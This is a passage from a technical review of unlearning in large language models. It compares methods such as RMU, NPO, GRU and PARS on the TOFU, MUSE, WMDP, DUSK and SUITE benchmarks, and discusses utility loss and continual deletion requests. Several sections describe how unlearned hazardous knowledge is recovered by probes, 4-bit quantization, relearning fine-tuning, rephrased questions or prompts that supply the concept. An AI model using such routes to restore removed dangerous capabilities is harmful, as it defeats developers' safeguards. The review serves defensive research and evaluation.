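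Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the probes often recovered more knowledge than appeared in the models' output. RMU had looked successful in earlier tests that used simpler probes and multiple-choice questions, but the new probes, which write out an answer, recovered much more from the same kind of model.

These results are somewhat weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a probe tested on a held-out question has probably been trained on other facts about the same author and may use them to predict the answer. Training probes on a reference model retrained without the forgotten data would show how much they can predict this way. Still, the gap between what the probes recover and what the model outputs is hard to reconcile with the claim that the knowledge is gone.

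Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare the internal effects of 12 methods. For each weight, they measure how strongly a small change would affect the model's loss on a given text, and how much this sensitivity shifts during unlearning. Methods with similar forgetting scores could have very different internal effects. On WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, three methods changed this sensitivity by less than 0.1% on hazardous text, while RMU changed it by about 7% on hazardous text and 6% on related harmless text. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large shift doesn't prove the knowledge was removed.

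### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantize a finished model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group. Quantization can undo unlearning even when nobody intends harm. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, with unlearning methods designed to protect utility, full-precision models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit quantization, they kept 83%.

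*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary fine-tuning often changes the weights too little to survive the rounding in quantization. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. Small changes are attractive because they are less likely to damage the model's other abilities, but quantization is more likely to erase them.

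The effect of quantization depends on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gives 4-bit results for four of MUSE's forget scores. On one of them, SimNPO rose from zero to 71.3, and NPO with a KL retain term rose from zero to 49.2. RMU's scores fell on all four, so quantization did not bring the knowledge back. Gradient ascent stayed at zero because the model had collapsed. A single test is not enough to rely on, however, because Deeb and Roger, and Doshi and Stickland, recovered most of the knowledge from RMU models by retraining them.

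Abitante and colleagues propose low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a remedy. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while the thin matrices of rank 16 contain about 131,000. Concentrating the unlearning in so few numbers makes the effective change large enough to survive 4-bit rounding.

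Unlearning that survives quantization may not survive retraining. Yoon and colleagues found that retraining on similarly worded questions could reverse unlearning, whether it had used LoRA or updated all the weights. Doshi and Stickland used LoRA for gradient ascent, and retraining on ordinary web text restored the knowledge almost completely.

### Methods built to resist recovery

If hidden activations retain the answer, a developer can train against the probes that read it. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression). They train probes to recover forgotten text from several layers, and update the model to make the best probes fail:

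$$\min_\theta\left[L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{n}\,L_{\text{probe}}(\theta,\phi^*)\right].$$

Here $\phi^*$ stands for the best probes for the current model, $n$ is the number of layers they cover, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weighting coefficients. The minus sign rewards the model when the probes do badly. Since the model keeps changing, the probes have to keep learning.

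On MUSE's news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Word-for-word recall before | Word-for-word recall after | Questions answered before | Questions answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
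| NPO with SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) is an earlier defence that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. After retraining, PARS scored 35% lower than SAM on word-for-word recall and 10% lower on questions. Some of the increases in scores after retraining probably reflect new learning, because gradient difference and SimNPO ended above the original model's word-for-word score of 56.3. PARS helps, but its model still scored far higher on questions than the 33.3 that Fan and colleagues reported for a retrained reference model on the same benchmark.

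Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the weakness to the directions in which unlearning moves the activations. They used principal component analysis to find the directions, or components, along which the activations vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed these components most, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change in minor components, along which the activations vary little.

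Their explanation relies on a simplified, linear model of training. If activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along component $k$, the share of the change that relearning reverses after $T$ steps is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose $cT = 3$. A component with variance 1 recovers by 95%, while a component with variance 0.01 recovers by only 3%. Relearning text tends to vary along the same dominant components as the forgotten text, so training on it quickly repairs them.

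Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the average activation and the strongest components before they compute the unlearning loss. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). They add it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. They also combine it with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient. These are some of their results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's test:

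| Method | MMLU | Forgotten questions after unlearning | Held-out questions after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination leaves accuracy not far above the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. It did even better on the biology questions, with 26.4% after relearning. This is the strongest reply to Deeb and Roger here, because the test uses their attack on knowledge from pretraining. However, MCU achieves little without CIR, which accounts for most of the improvement. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the last two columns, which MCU reduces from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but about half of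 that reduction comes from a higher starting score. They did not test quantization or prompts designed to get around the unlearning.

A more drastic answer is to discard the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first applies gradient difference, RMU or a similar unlearning method to a model, then trains a student with random initial weights to copy that model's outputs. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but never affects its outputs cannot reach the student.

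The experiments compare how fast the teacher, the student and a model trained on filtered data relearn the forgotten material. One version uses Korean and English text, and another uses arithmetic problems and English text. During distillation, the student trains on the original pretraining data for as many steps as the pretrained model did. This is a serious drawback, since the purpose of unlearning was to avoid training again from the beginning. The result also depends on how well the teacher suppresses the forgotten material in its outputs. If the teacher still gives a small probability to a forgotten answer, the student can learn a trace of it.

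### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Even perfect removal would not stop a model from using knowledge that someone gives it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning". A user describes a forgotten concept in the prompt and asks the model to reason about it. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $x$ a question about the forgotten subject, ununlearning succeeds when

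$$\hat M(\text{description} + x) \approx M(x).$$

Their main example is a model whose knowledge of tigers has been removed. It retains the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs to describe other animals, including zebras. A user can define a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can then answer questions about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the component concepts as well, which would make the model worse at zoology.

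A retrained reference has the same weakness, so better unlearning cannot remove it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to stop a model from helping with a dangerous task also needs to filter prompts and answers. They don't think filters are a complete solution either, because harmless pieces of information can combine into something harmful, and whether a request is dangerous may depend on its context.

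The argument rests on examples and includes no experiments measuring how often such descriptions work. The user also has to know enough to supply the missing information. Explaining what a tiger is takes one sentence, but supplying the missing steps of a difficult laboratory procedure requires expertise. Removal may therefore still stop a novice, even if it wouldn't stop an expert or someone who can paste the right document into the prompt.

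Shumailov and colleagues limit their claim to controlling what a model can do. Privacy is different because a user who types a person's deleted address into the prompt learns nothing new when the model repeats it.

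## Why forgetting costs utility and the balance is hard to set

Fine-tuning can leave much of the unwanted knowledge in the weights and still damage knowledge the model should keep. The damage occurs because the same weights are used for many subjects, which researchers call entanglement. The weights that help a model explain how a vaccine works also help it explain how a virus spreads, so an update that weakens one answer can weaken the other.

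### Conflicting gradients

A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. Most fine-tuning methods combine a forget loss with a retain loss. Call their gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the forget loss changes the retain loss by about

$$-\eta\,(g_f\cdot g_r).$$

If the dot product is negative, the retain loss goes up.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients of its forget and retain losses are $g_f=(3,-1)$ and $g_r=(-1,2)$. Their dot product is $-3-2=-5$. A gradient descent step on the forget loss with a step size of 0.01 lowers that loss by about 0.10 and raises the retain loss by about 0.05.

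Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, tracked the angle between the two gradients while they unlearned TOFU's 5% split. With both gradient ascent and NPO, the gradients came into sharp conflict during training and the retain loss rose. Their remedy, gradient rectified unlearning (GRU), leaves an update alone if the dot product is zero or positive. Otherwise it adds just enough of the retain gradient to bring the dot product to zero:

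$$\tilde g_f = g_f + \frac{\max(-g_f\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

In the example, the fraction is $5/5=1$, so the corrected gradient is $(3,-1)+(-1,2)=(2,1)$. A step along it leaves the retain loss roughly unchanged, but the forget loss falls by only 0.05, half as much as without the correction. In general, the corrected step keeps a share $1-\cos^2\varphi$ of the progress on forgetting, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. That share is 99% at 95 degrees, half at 135 degrees (as here), and 3% at 170 degrees. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the correction cancels the whole step.

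Gradient difference with $\lambda=1$ adds the two gradients, which here also gives $(2,1)$. If the forget gradient grows tenfold, to $(30,-10)$, the sum becomes $(29,-8)$, and a step along it raises the retain loss by about 0.45. GRU adds ten times as much of the retain gradient, which gives $(20,10)$ and still doesn't raise the retain loss. A fixed $\lambda$ suits only one ratio of gradient sizes, and that ratio changes during training.

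The protection is only approximate, because the calculation treats the loss as linear and real losses curve. GRU therefore caps the length of each step. It also averages the retain gradient over recent batches, since a single batch gives a noisy estimate. More seriously, the correction protects only what the retain data represent. TOFU's retain set covers other invented authors, so its gradient is of little use for predicting what would harm the model's knowledge of chemistry. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRU depends heavily on the quality of the retain data.

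They added GRU to five methods on TOFU and report better forgetting and better utility for all of them. With Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, the logarithm of gradient ascent's forget quality rose from −16.9 to −3.5, which still fails the test; the retrained reference scores zero. Forget quality measures resemblance to that reference, and a less damaged model probably resembles it more, which would explain why restricting the forget update improves the score.

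Wang and colleagues also tried a variant for developers who have no retain data. It processes the deleted examples one at a time and treats the others as the material to protect. On the 10% split with Llama-2-7B, model utility was 0.47, compared with 0.29 for NPO without retain data and 0.63 before unlearning. The variant again failed the forget-quality test. The utility score suggests that even a poor substitute for the retain set helps, presumably because the other deleted examples are at least ordinary English.

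### Testing entanglement directly

Gradient conflict shows how damage can occur at a given step, but not whether a less entangled model would be damaged less. Earlier experiments on entanglement changed the data or the unlearning algorithm and kept the model fixed. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) changed the model and kept the data and algorithm fixed. They trained six small models (254 million parameters) on English Wikipedia, separating biology from everything else to a different degree in each, and then made all six unlearn biology.

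To separate the subjects, they used a training technique called selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads for biology, along with 64 of the 4,096 units in the part of the layer after the attention heads. Training on a biology article changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model would learn to work without them. The remaining articles trained all the weights as usual. They trained one model without the technique and applied it to the others for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

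Wybitul and colleagues checked the result by comparing the models' final-layer activations on biology articles with those on other articles. On all three measures they used, the two sets of activations moved further apart as the technique took up more of the training, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%.

They then applied three unlearning methods without giving them any information about the reserved weights. Two were WGA and RMU. The third, weight divergence regularization, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. To compare the models fairly, they looked at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

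| Unlearning method | Retain damage in the ordinary model, relative to the most separated models |
|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times |

The WGA result is the clearest, because the ordinary model did worst at every level of forgetting. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so a fourfold difference matters less there. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the most separated ones. With weight divergence regularization, the error ranges overlapped. That method never trains on the forget set, which may be why separation made so little difference.

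The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues concede that their training may have changed other properties of the models. Location is an obvious candidate, because selective gradient masking is designed to concentrate a subject in particular weights. The biology may therefore have been easier to remove partly because it was stored in one place. Still, the data and algorithms were the same for all six models, so the cause must lie in how the models had learned. This is much better evidence than the earlier experiments could provide.

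This method is little help to a developer with a finished model, because the subject to separate must be chosen before training begins. In the experiment, there was also more damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science than to less closely related subjects. The unlearning methods were given no retain data from these neighbouring fields.

### Searching for the right settings

The utility lost to unlearning is hard to plan for because it varies with the settings and the training run gives little warning of it. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang and colleagues compared training loss with test results on TOFU's 10% split. The training loss moved steadily in one direction, while the test results improved at first and then got worse. A developer who watches only the training loss therefore can't tell when to stop, whereas in ordinary training a falling loss usually means a better model.

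Stopping unlearning too late can ruin the model. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) found that utility on the Harry Potter version of MUSE fell to near zero after a certain number of training steps, both with gradient ascent and with NPO combined with sharpness-aware minimization.

Good settings also fail to carry over. Yang and colleagues needed up to seven rounds of tuning to find the best settings for one model and dataset, and another six when they changed either. A separate study shows how much the model matters. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, unlearned TOFU's 5% split from two models of similar size, apparently with the same settings. The scores measure how many words the answers share with the correct ones, from 0 to 100:

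| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, forget set | Llama-3.1-8B, retain set | Qwen3-8B, forget set | Qwen3-8B, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO | 27.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |

Gradient ascent with a KL term barely changed Llama's scores but more than halved Qwen's on both the forget and retain sets. NPO lowered Llama's forget-set score the most, by 22.8 points (46%), but it also lowered the score on the authors the model should have remembered by 15.8 points (31%). On Qwen, NPO did worse than gradient difference on both sets. Without a retrained model for comparison, these results don't show how far the forget score should fall.

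Yang and colleagues propose to replace most of the tuning with averaging. Each model is a long list of weights, and a program can average two models weight by weight. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_1$ an unlearned one, then

$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_1$$

gives a whole range of models between them. Many of these turn out to work well, and the best is often better than any model that came directly out of training. Testing them is also cheap. One NPO run on Llama-3.2-3B took 31 minutes, while a quick measurement of extraction strength took about seven seconds.

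EfficientSoup, their method for developers who have done little tuning, starts with two unlearned models that differ only in their random seed. It searches along the line between the original model and the better of the two, repeatedly narrowing the range to find the best mixture. It then searches between that mixture and the other unlearned model. The whole search tests six to eight mixtures.

Averaging cut the computation by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. Most of the reduction comes from training two models instead of the seven that Yang and colleagues allowed for ordinary tuning on TOFU, which alone would give a factor of 3.5. A developer who would have stopped after four runs would save much less computation. The averaged models were also usually better. With gradient difference on Llama-3.2-3B, a combined score for forgetting and retention rose from 5.6 to 7.8. The quality of the answers about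 deleted authors rose only from 0.05 to 2.2, compared with 6.3 for the original model, because gradient difference never taught the model to answer sensibly and averaging can't add that ability.

### One score for two goals

To choose among mixtures automatically, the search needs a single number. Yang and colleagues use a deviation score, which combines a model's score on the forget set, $f$, with its score on the retain set, $r$. Both run from 0 to 1, and a lower deviation is better:

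$$\text{deviation} = 100\sqrt{f^2+(1-r)^2}.$$

The formula measures a model's distance from an ideal model that gets nothing right on the forget set and everything right on the retain set. If one model scores 0.1 on the forget set and 0.6 on the retain set, its deviation is $100\sqrt{0.01+0.16}$, or 41. A second model with scores of 0.3 and 0.9 has a deviation of $100\sqrt{0.09+0.01}$, or 32, so it ranks better.

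Whether the second model is better depends on what the developer has to delete. If the forget set holds medical records, a score of 0.3 may be unacceptable however useful the model remains. But suppressing old news articles further would not justify losing 40% of the retained knowledge. The formula sets a fixed tradeoff between forgetting and utility, with no mathematical justification for applying it to a particular case.

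The ideal is also wrong if retraining is the standard. The retrained model for MUSE's news articles scored 33.3 out of 100 on questions about the deleted articles and 53.8 on questions about the others, which gives a deviation of 57. A model that also scored 53.8 on the others but answered no question about the deleted articles would have a deviation of 46. The formula would rank this model above the retrained one, although it has forgotten too much.

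Combined scores can also hide bad answers, as they did with WGA. Gradient difference raised Llama-3.2-1B's result on Yang and colleagues' statistical score from 5.2 to 6.1, but the judged quality of the model's answers about deleted authors fell from 5.0 to 0.2. Lin and colleagues do not combine forgetting and retention, because a single score would hide the trade-off.

A single number is reasonable when a program has to rank mixtures in seconds. For the final choice, a developer would do better to set a minimum standard of forgetting and then pick the model that meets it and retains the most.

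### When deleted and retained data overlap

All these scores depend on sorting knowledge cleanly into a set to forget and a set to keep. In many benchmarks this is easy because the two sets have little in common. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built a benchmark called BLUR, describe an awkward case in which a model has unlearned how to make biological weapons and a user asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question could belong to either set, because Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon.

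Documents overlap in the same way. A newspaper may demand the deletion of its report on an earthquake, but Wikipedia describes the same earthquake. A model retrained without the report would lose the newspaper's wording and keep the facts. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to test whether unlearning has the same result. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as interviews and lists. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of its own. A model that unlearns one document should forget that document's own 12 professors and remember the rest.

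These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B, measured by the overlap between its answers and the correct ones:

| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
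| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

Across the nine methods tested, the score on shared facts fell to between 33.5 and 74.0, even though four of the five documents still supported those facts. Scores on the facts that should have been removed stayed between 24 and 55. Most methods stopped the model from reproducing the deleted text, so they would have looked successful on a test that measured only copying.

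The size of the damage partly reflects the test's design. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first pass through the data that brought its score on the other documents' own facts below 70, so every method had to do noticeable harm before it was stopped. This rule doesn't explain why the harm came before the forgetting was complete, or why eight of the nine methods lowered scores on shared facts proportionally more than scores on the other documents' own facts. The ninth method, RMU, lowered both about equally.

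A broad test of ability would have missed most of this loss. The average score on six general benchmarks, including MMLU, was 40.6 for the retrained reference and between 35.8 and 40.3 after unlearning. A developer who checks only MMLU can conclude that unlearning did almost no harm even when the model has lost a quarter or more of what it knew about closely related material.

BLUR tests prompts that combine a question about material to be forgotten with one about material to be retained. Hu and colleagues joined a question about Harry Potter to one about a different fantasy series and measured how much the answer to the second question overlapped with the original model's answer. After gradient ascent, the overlap was 0.31 when they asked the retained question alone and 0.14 when they asked both. On questions about real celebrities and unrelated subjects, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09. NPO showed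 a similar pattern. A retrained model should not have this difficulty, since it would not know the answer to the first question.

These drops probably overstate the effect of unlearning. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the original model's answers change when it receives two questions at once, so some of the loss could come from the format. But Ren and colleagues had found the same effect with paired questions that their models could answer separately, so the format is unlikely to explain all of the loss.

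A second BLUR test avoids the problem because it hardly changes the question. Hu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with a term from the hazardous texts that the model had unlearned. In one example, they added the name of a viral enzyme to the options for a question about abstract algebra. With gradient ascent and NPO, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but with RMU it fell from 61% to 50%. A single hazardous term seems to be enough to scramble an RMU model's activations.

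### Other ways of asking

The wording of the questions can change the result of an unlearning test as much as the choice of data. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning of real events with a benchmark called SUITE. One topic is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, a reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and an indirect question asks how long the flight in the January 1986 disaster lasted, without naming the shuttle.

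They first trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget 25 facts about the disaster using only direct questions, as an earlier benchmark does. The table gives the percentage of facts that at least one version of the question still revealed. The last column is accuracy on other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, which the model should have kept:

| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Other facts about the shuttle |
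|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 16 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 |

PDU, a newer method, reduces the forget loss while trying to keep the retain loss below a set limit, and adjusts the balance between the two during training. Counting all the question forms, NPO, PDU and RMU left between 92% and 100% of the facts exposed, although every method looked successful on direct questions alone. All four methods also removed most or all of the harmless facts about the shuttle.

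The reverse questions make the failure look somewhat worse than it is. All 25 have the same answer, the Challenger disaster, so a model can get them all right by keeping one strong association. The indirect questions are better evidence because each asks for a separate fact. With these questions, NPO and PDU expose about a quarter of the facts, a much milder failure, but RMU still goes from 4% to 80%.

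The RMU model also reacted to the name itself. When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter of the word "Challenger" is the first to occur twice, the model just repeated the word "Answer". It did this for every capitalised use of "Challenger", whatever the subject, but not for "challenger" in lower case.

Much of the problem lay in the training data. Peleg and colleagues trained the models again with direct and reverse questions and a fuller retain set, which added other facts about the shuttle, questions that use the word "Challenger" in other senses, and questions with the same form as the forget questions but different subjects. Gradient difference, one of the oldest methods, improved most in retention. Its average score on all retained material rose from 24 to 45, compared with 51 for the original model. The share of facts that at least one question could reveal fell from 16% to 4%. For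 NPO this share fell from 96% to 12% with almost no change in retention, and for PDU it fell from 92% to 36% with better retention. RMU did not improve and still revealed every fact.

With their own method, JensUn++, the model lost less than one point of retention and revealed none of the 25 facts. JensUn++ trains the model to refuse, and rescales the forget loss at each step to keep its gradient about as large as the retain gradient. Peleg and colleagues tuned it on this topic and this model, so the figure is a best case. Even so, the result suggests that a good part of the usual loss comes from poor data and a badly set balance, and only the rest from entanglement that no method can avoid. The drawback is that someone has to specify in detail what to forget and what to keep for every deletion.

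The system around a model can change the result again. Lin and colleagues placed their unlearned models inside agents, programs that let a model look things up and take actions, each with a stored memory and a search tool. On Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent with a KL term caused the most forgetting when they tested the model alone, with a forget score of 16.8. In the complete agent, its forget score rose to 36.9, the highest of the three methods, and its retain score rose from 19.1 to 63.0.

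The cause isn't clear. Lin and colleagues write in one place that the memory and search data held nothing about the deleted authors, but elsewhere describe a search index with records for all 200 authors. The memory may have supplied the answers, or it may have helped the model use what its weights still held. Either way, the model's score when tested alone was a poor guide to what the agent would reveal.

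### Four requirements at once

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) adds two things that a person who requests deletion might care about besides forgetting and retention. The first is leakage, meaning that an outsider who questions the model shouldn't be able to tell from unusual answers that someone's data was deleted. The second is auditability, which means that the company can produce evidence that it carried out the deletion.

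They base this evidence on the original model's probabilities, $p_0$, and the unlearned model's, $p_u$. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the audit score is the average drop in log-probability:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_0(y_t) - \log p_u(y_t)\right].$$

If unlearning cuts the probability of each token from 0.90 to 0.09, $G$ is about 2.3. For a retained answer, $G$ should be near zero. A method is auditable if $G$ reliably separates deleted data from retained data.

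Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods on TOFU's 10% split. None met all four requirements:

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Leakage | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Fails | Fails | Partial | Fails |
| Gradient difference | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| WGA | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| DPO | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| NPO | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
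| SimNPO | Partial | Fails | Partial | Passes |
| RMU | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| CEU | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| UNDIAL | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| PDU | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| SatImp | Fails | Fails | Partial | Fails |

Tiwary and colleagues class CEU with RMU. SatImp, like WGA, gives different parts of the training data different weights. Retention was by far the most common failure, and only DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal, passed on it. NPO, PDU and UNDIAL failed only on retention.

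Auditability is the weakest of the four tests. The company calculates the score itself, so the person who asked for deletion has to trust the result. The score also shows only that the answer has become less likely, which suppression also achieves. RMU passes, although Deeb and Roger recovered most of the supposedly deleted knowledge from RMU models. And if a model never learned much from someone's data, deleting that data properly would leave almost no gap.

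The verdicts also seem to depend on the size of the model. Tiwary and colleagues give separate scores for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, where 1 is the best score on every measure. On the same split, RMU, WGA and SatImp scored above 0.98 for retention, although all three fail on retention in the table. DPO and PDU also scored above 0.9 for retention. But these five methods scored at most 0.71 on leakage. The other six scored at least 0.86 on leakage but at most 0.61 on retention.

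The two groups don't overlap at all, probably because odd answers about a deleted author stand out when a model otherwise behaves normally, but not when unlearning has damaged all its answers. Tiwary and colleagues try to avoid this with a second round of training and a filter that checks each draft answer, so their system combines the two families.

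## What happens when deletion requests keep arriving

A deployed model may receive deletion requests for years. If the developer fine-tunes it for each one, every round starts from a model that earlier rounds have altered. Utility can fall further with each round, and a later round can bring back knowledge that an earlier one had suppressed.

A model that loses 3% of its remaining utility with each deletion request keeps $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%, after 20 requests. The percentage lost may also rise as requests accumulate. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the small model Phi-1.5 unlearn five groups of four TOFU authors, one group at a time, using NPO with a retain term. Utility fell from 0.52 to 0.48, 0.45, 0.38, 0.31 and then 0.18. The first request removed 8% of the model's utility and the fifth removed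 40% of what was left, even though the researchers halved the learning rate after each request.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues attribute the acceleration to similarity between the requests. Unlearning one group of authors also made the answers about the next group less likely, before that group's deletion was requested. Applying the usual amount of unlearning to partly forgotten material then changes the weights more than necessary. To check this, they unlearned each group separately from the original model, to about the same level of forgetting. This reduced utility less than unlearning the groups in sequence, and the difference tended to grow with later groups.

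### When forgotten subjects come back

In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) show the other failure, in which unlearned knowledge returns after later requests. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B unlearn three school subjects in turn and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Unlearning biology cut its biology accuracy from 0.640 to 0.363. That accuracy then rose to 0.411 after the model unlearned chemistry and to 0.447 after it unlearned physics. The model regained about 30% of the lost accuracy without being trained on biology again.

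To find the cause, the researchers took the model that had unlearned biology and computed two gradients for each layer, one for unlearning biology further and one for unlearning chemistry. In most layers the two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions, so a step that unlearned chemistry tended to reverse some of the biology unlearning. The gradients for biology and physics, measured after the chemistry round, conflicted even more.

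This explanation is plausible, but it may not be the only one. Wu and colleagues describe gradient ascent as including ordinary training on retained questions, and Doshi and Stickland found that ordinary training on unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge. Some of the recovery could therefore come from training on the retained questions.

They also tested several methods on four subjects. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the original model's level, then subtracted the score on forgotten subjects from the score on retained ones. Perfect unlearning scores 1 and an unchanged model scores 0:

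| Method | After one subject | After four subjects in turn | Four subjects at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.585 | 0.387 | 0.675 |
| NPO | 0.982 | 0.172 | 0.943 |
| RMU | 0.777 | 0.104 | 0.767 |
| O3 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| MRP | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.988 |

NPO's unlearning was nearly perfect at first, but after more deletion requests, the model's knowledge of the targeted subjects was nearly unchanged from the original. Its accuracy on retained subjects stayed within 5% of the original, so utility loss explains little of the decline in unlearning. Either the model regained subjects it had forgotten, or later rounds failed to remove the subjects they targeted.

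Interference between requests can deepen forgetting instead of restoring knowledge. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) used NPO to unlearn ten TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B in five requests. After each request, they tested the model on all the authors deleted so far. The overlap between its answers and the true ones fell from 0.36 after the first request to 0.21 after the fifth, while utility fell from 0.66 to 0.46. Unlearning one author may also suppress answers about the others because TOFU's authors all have the same kinds of questions and answers, whereas school subjects have less in common.

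### Keeping requests apart

One remedy is to give each request its own weights. O3, a method published in 2025, freezes the main model and trains low-rank adapters, the pairs of thin matrices used in LoRA. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, describe it as training a separate adapter for each request and keeping the adapters orthogonal, which should limit interference between them, but Belieni and colleagues describe a single shared adapter. A detector estimates how closely each query resembles the deleted data, and O3 applies the unlearning adapter in proportion to that estimate. The detector can miss queries about the deleted data, and anyone who has the weights can leave out the adapters.

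Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose adaptive localization of knowledge negation (ALKN), which changes the main weights but encourages each request to change different ones. They first train a copy of the model *on* the forget set, so that it knows the material better. They then move the current weights $\theta$ in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{copy}} - \theta).$$

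With $\lambda = 0.8$, the value they use, a weight that training raised from 0.50 to 0.60 ends at 0.42.

They make three changes to this basic method. The first reduces the effect of tokens that the model has already half forgotten. If the model gives a token probability $p$ before the request, its loss gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{10(1-p)}}.$$

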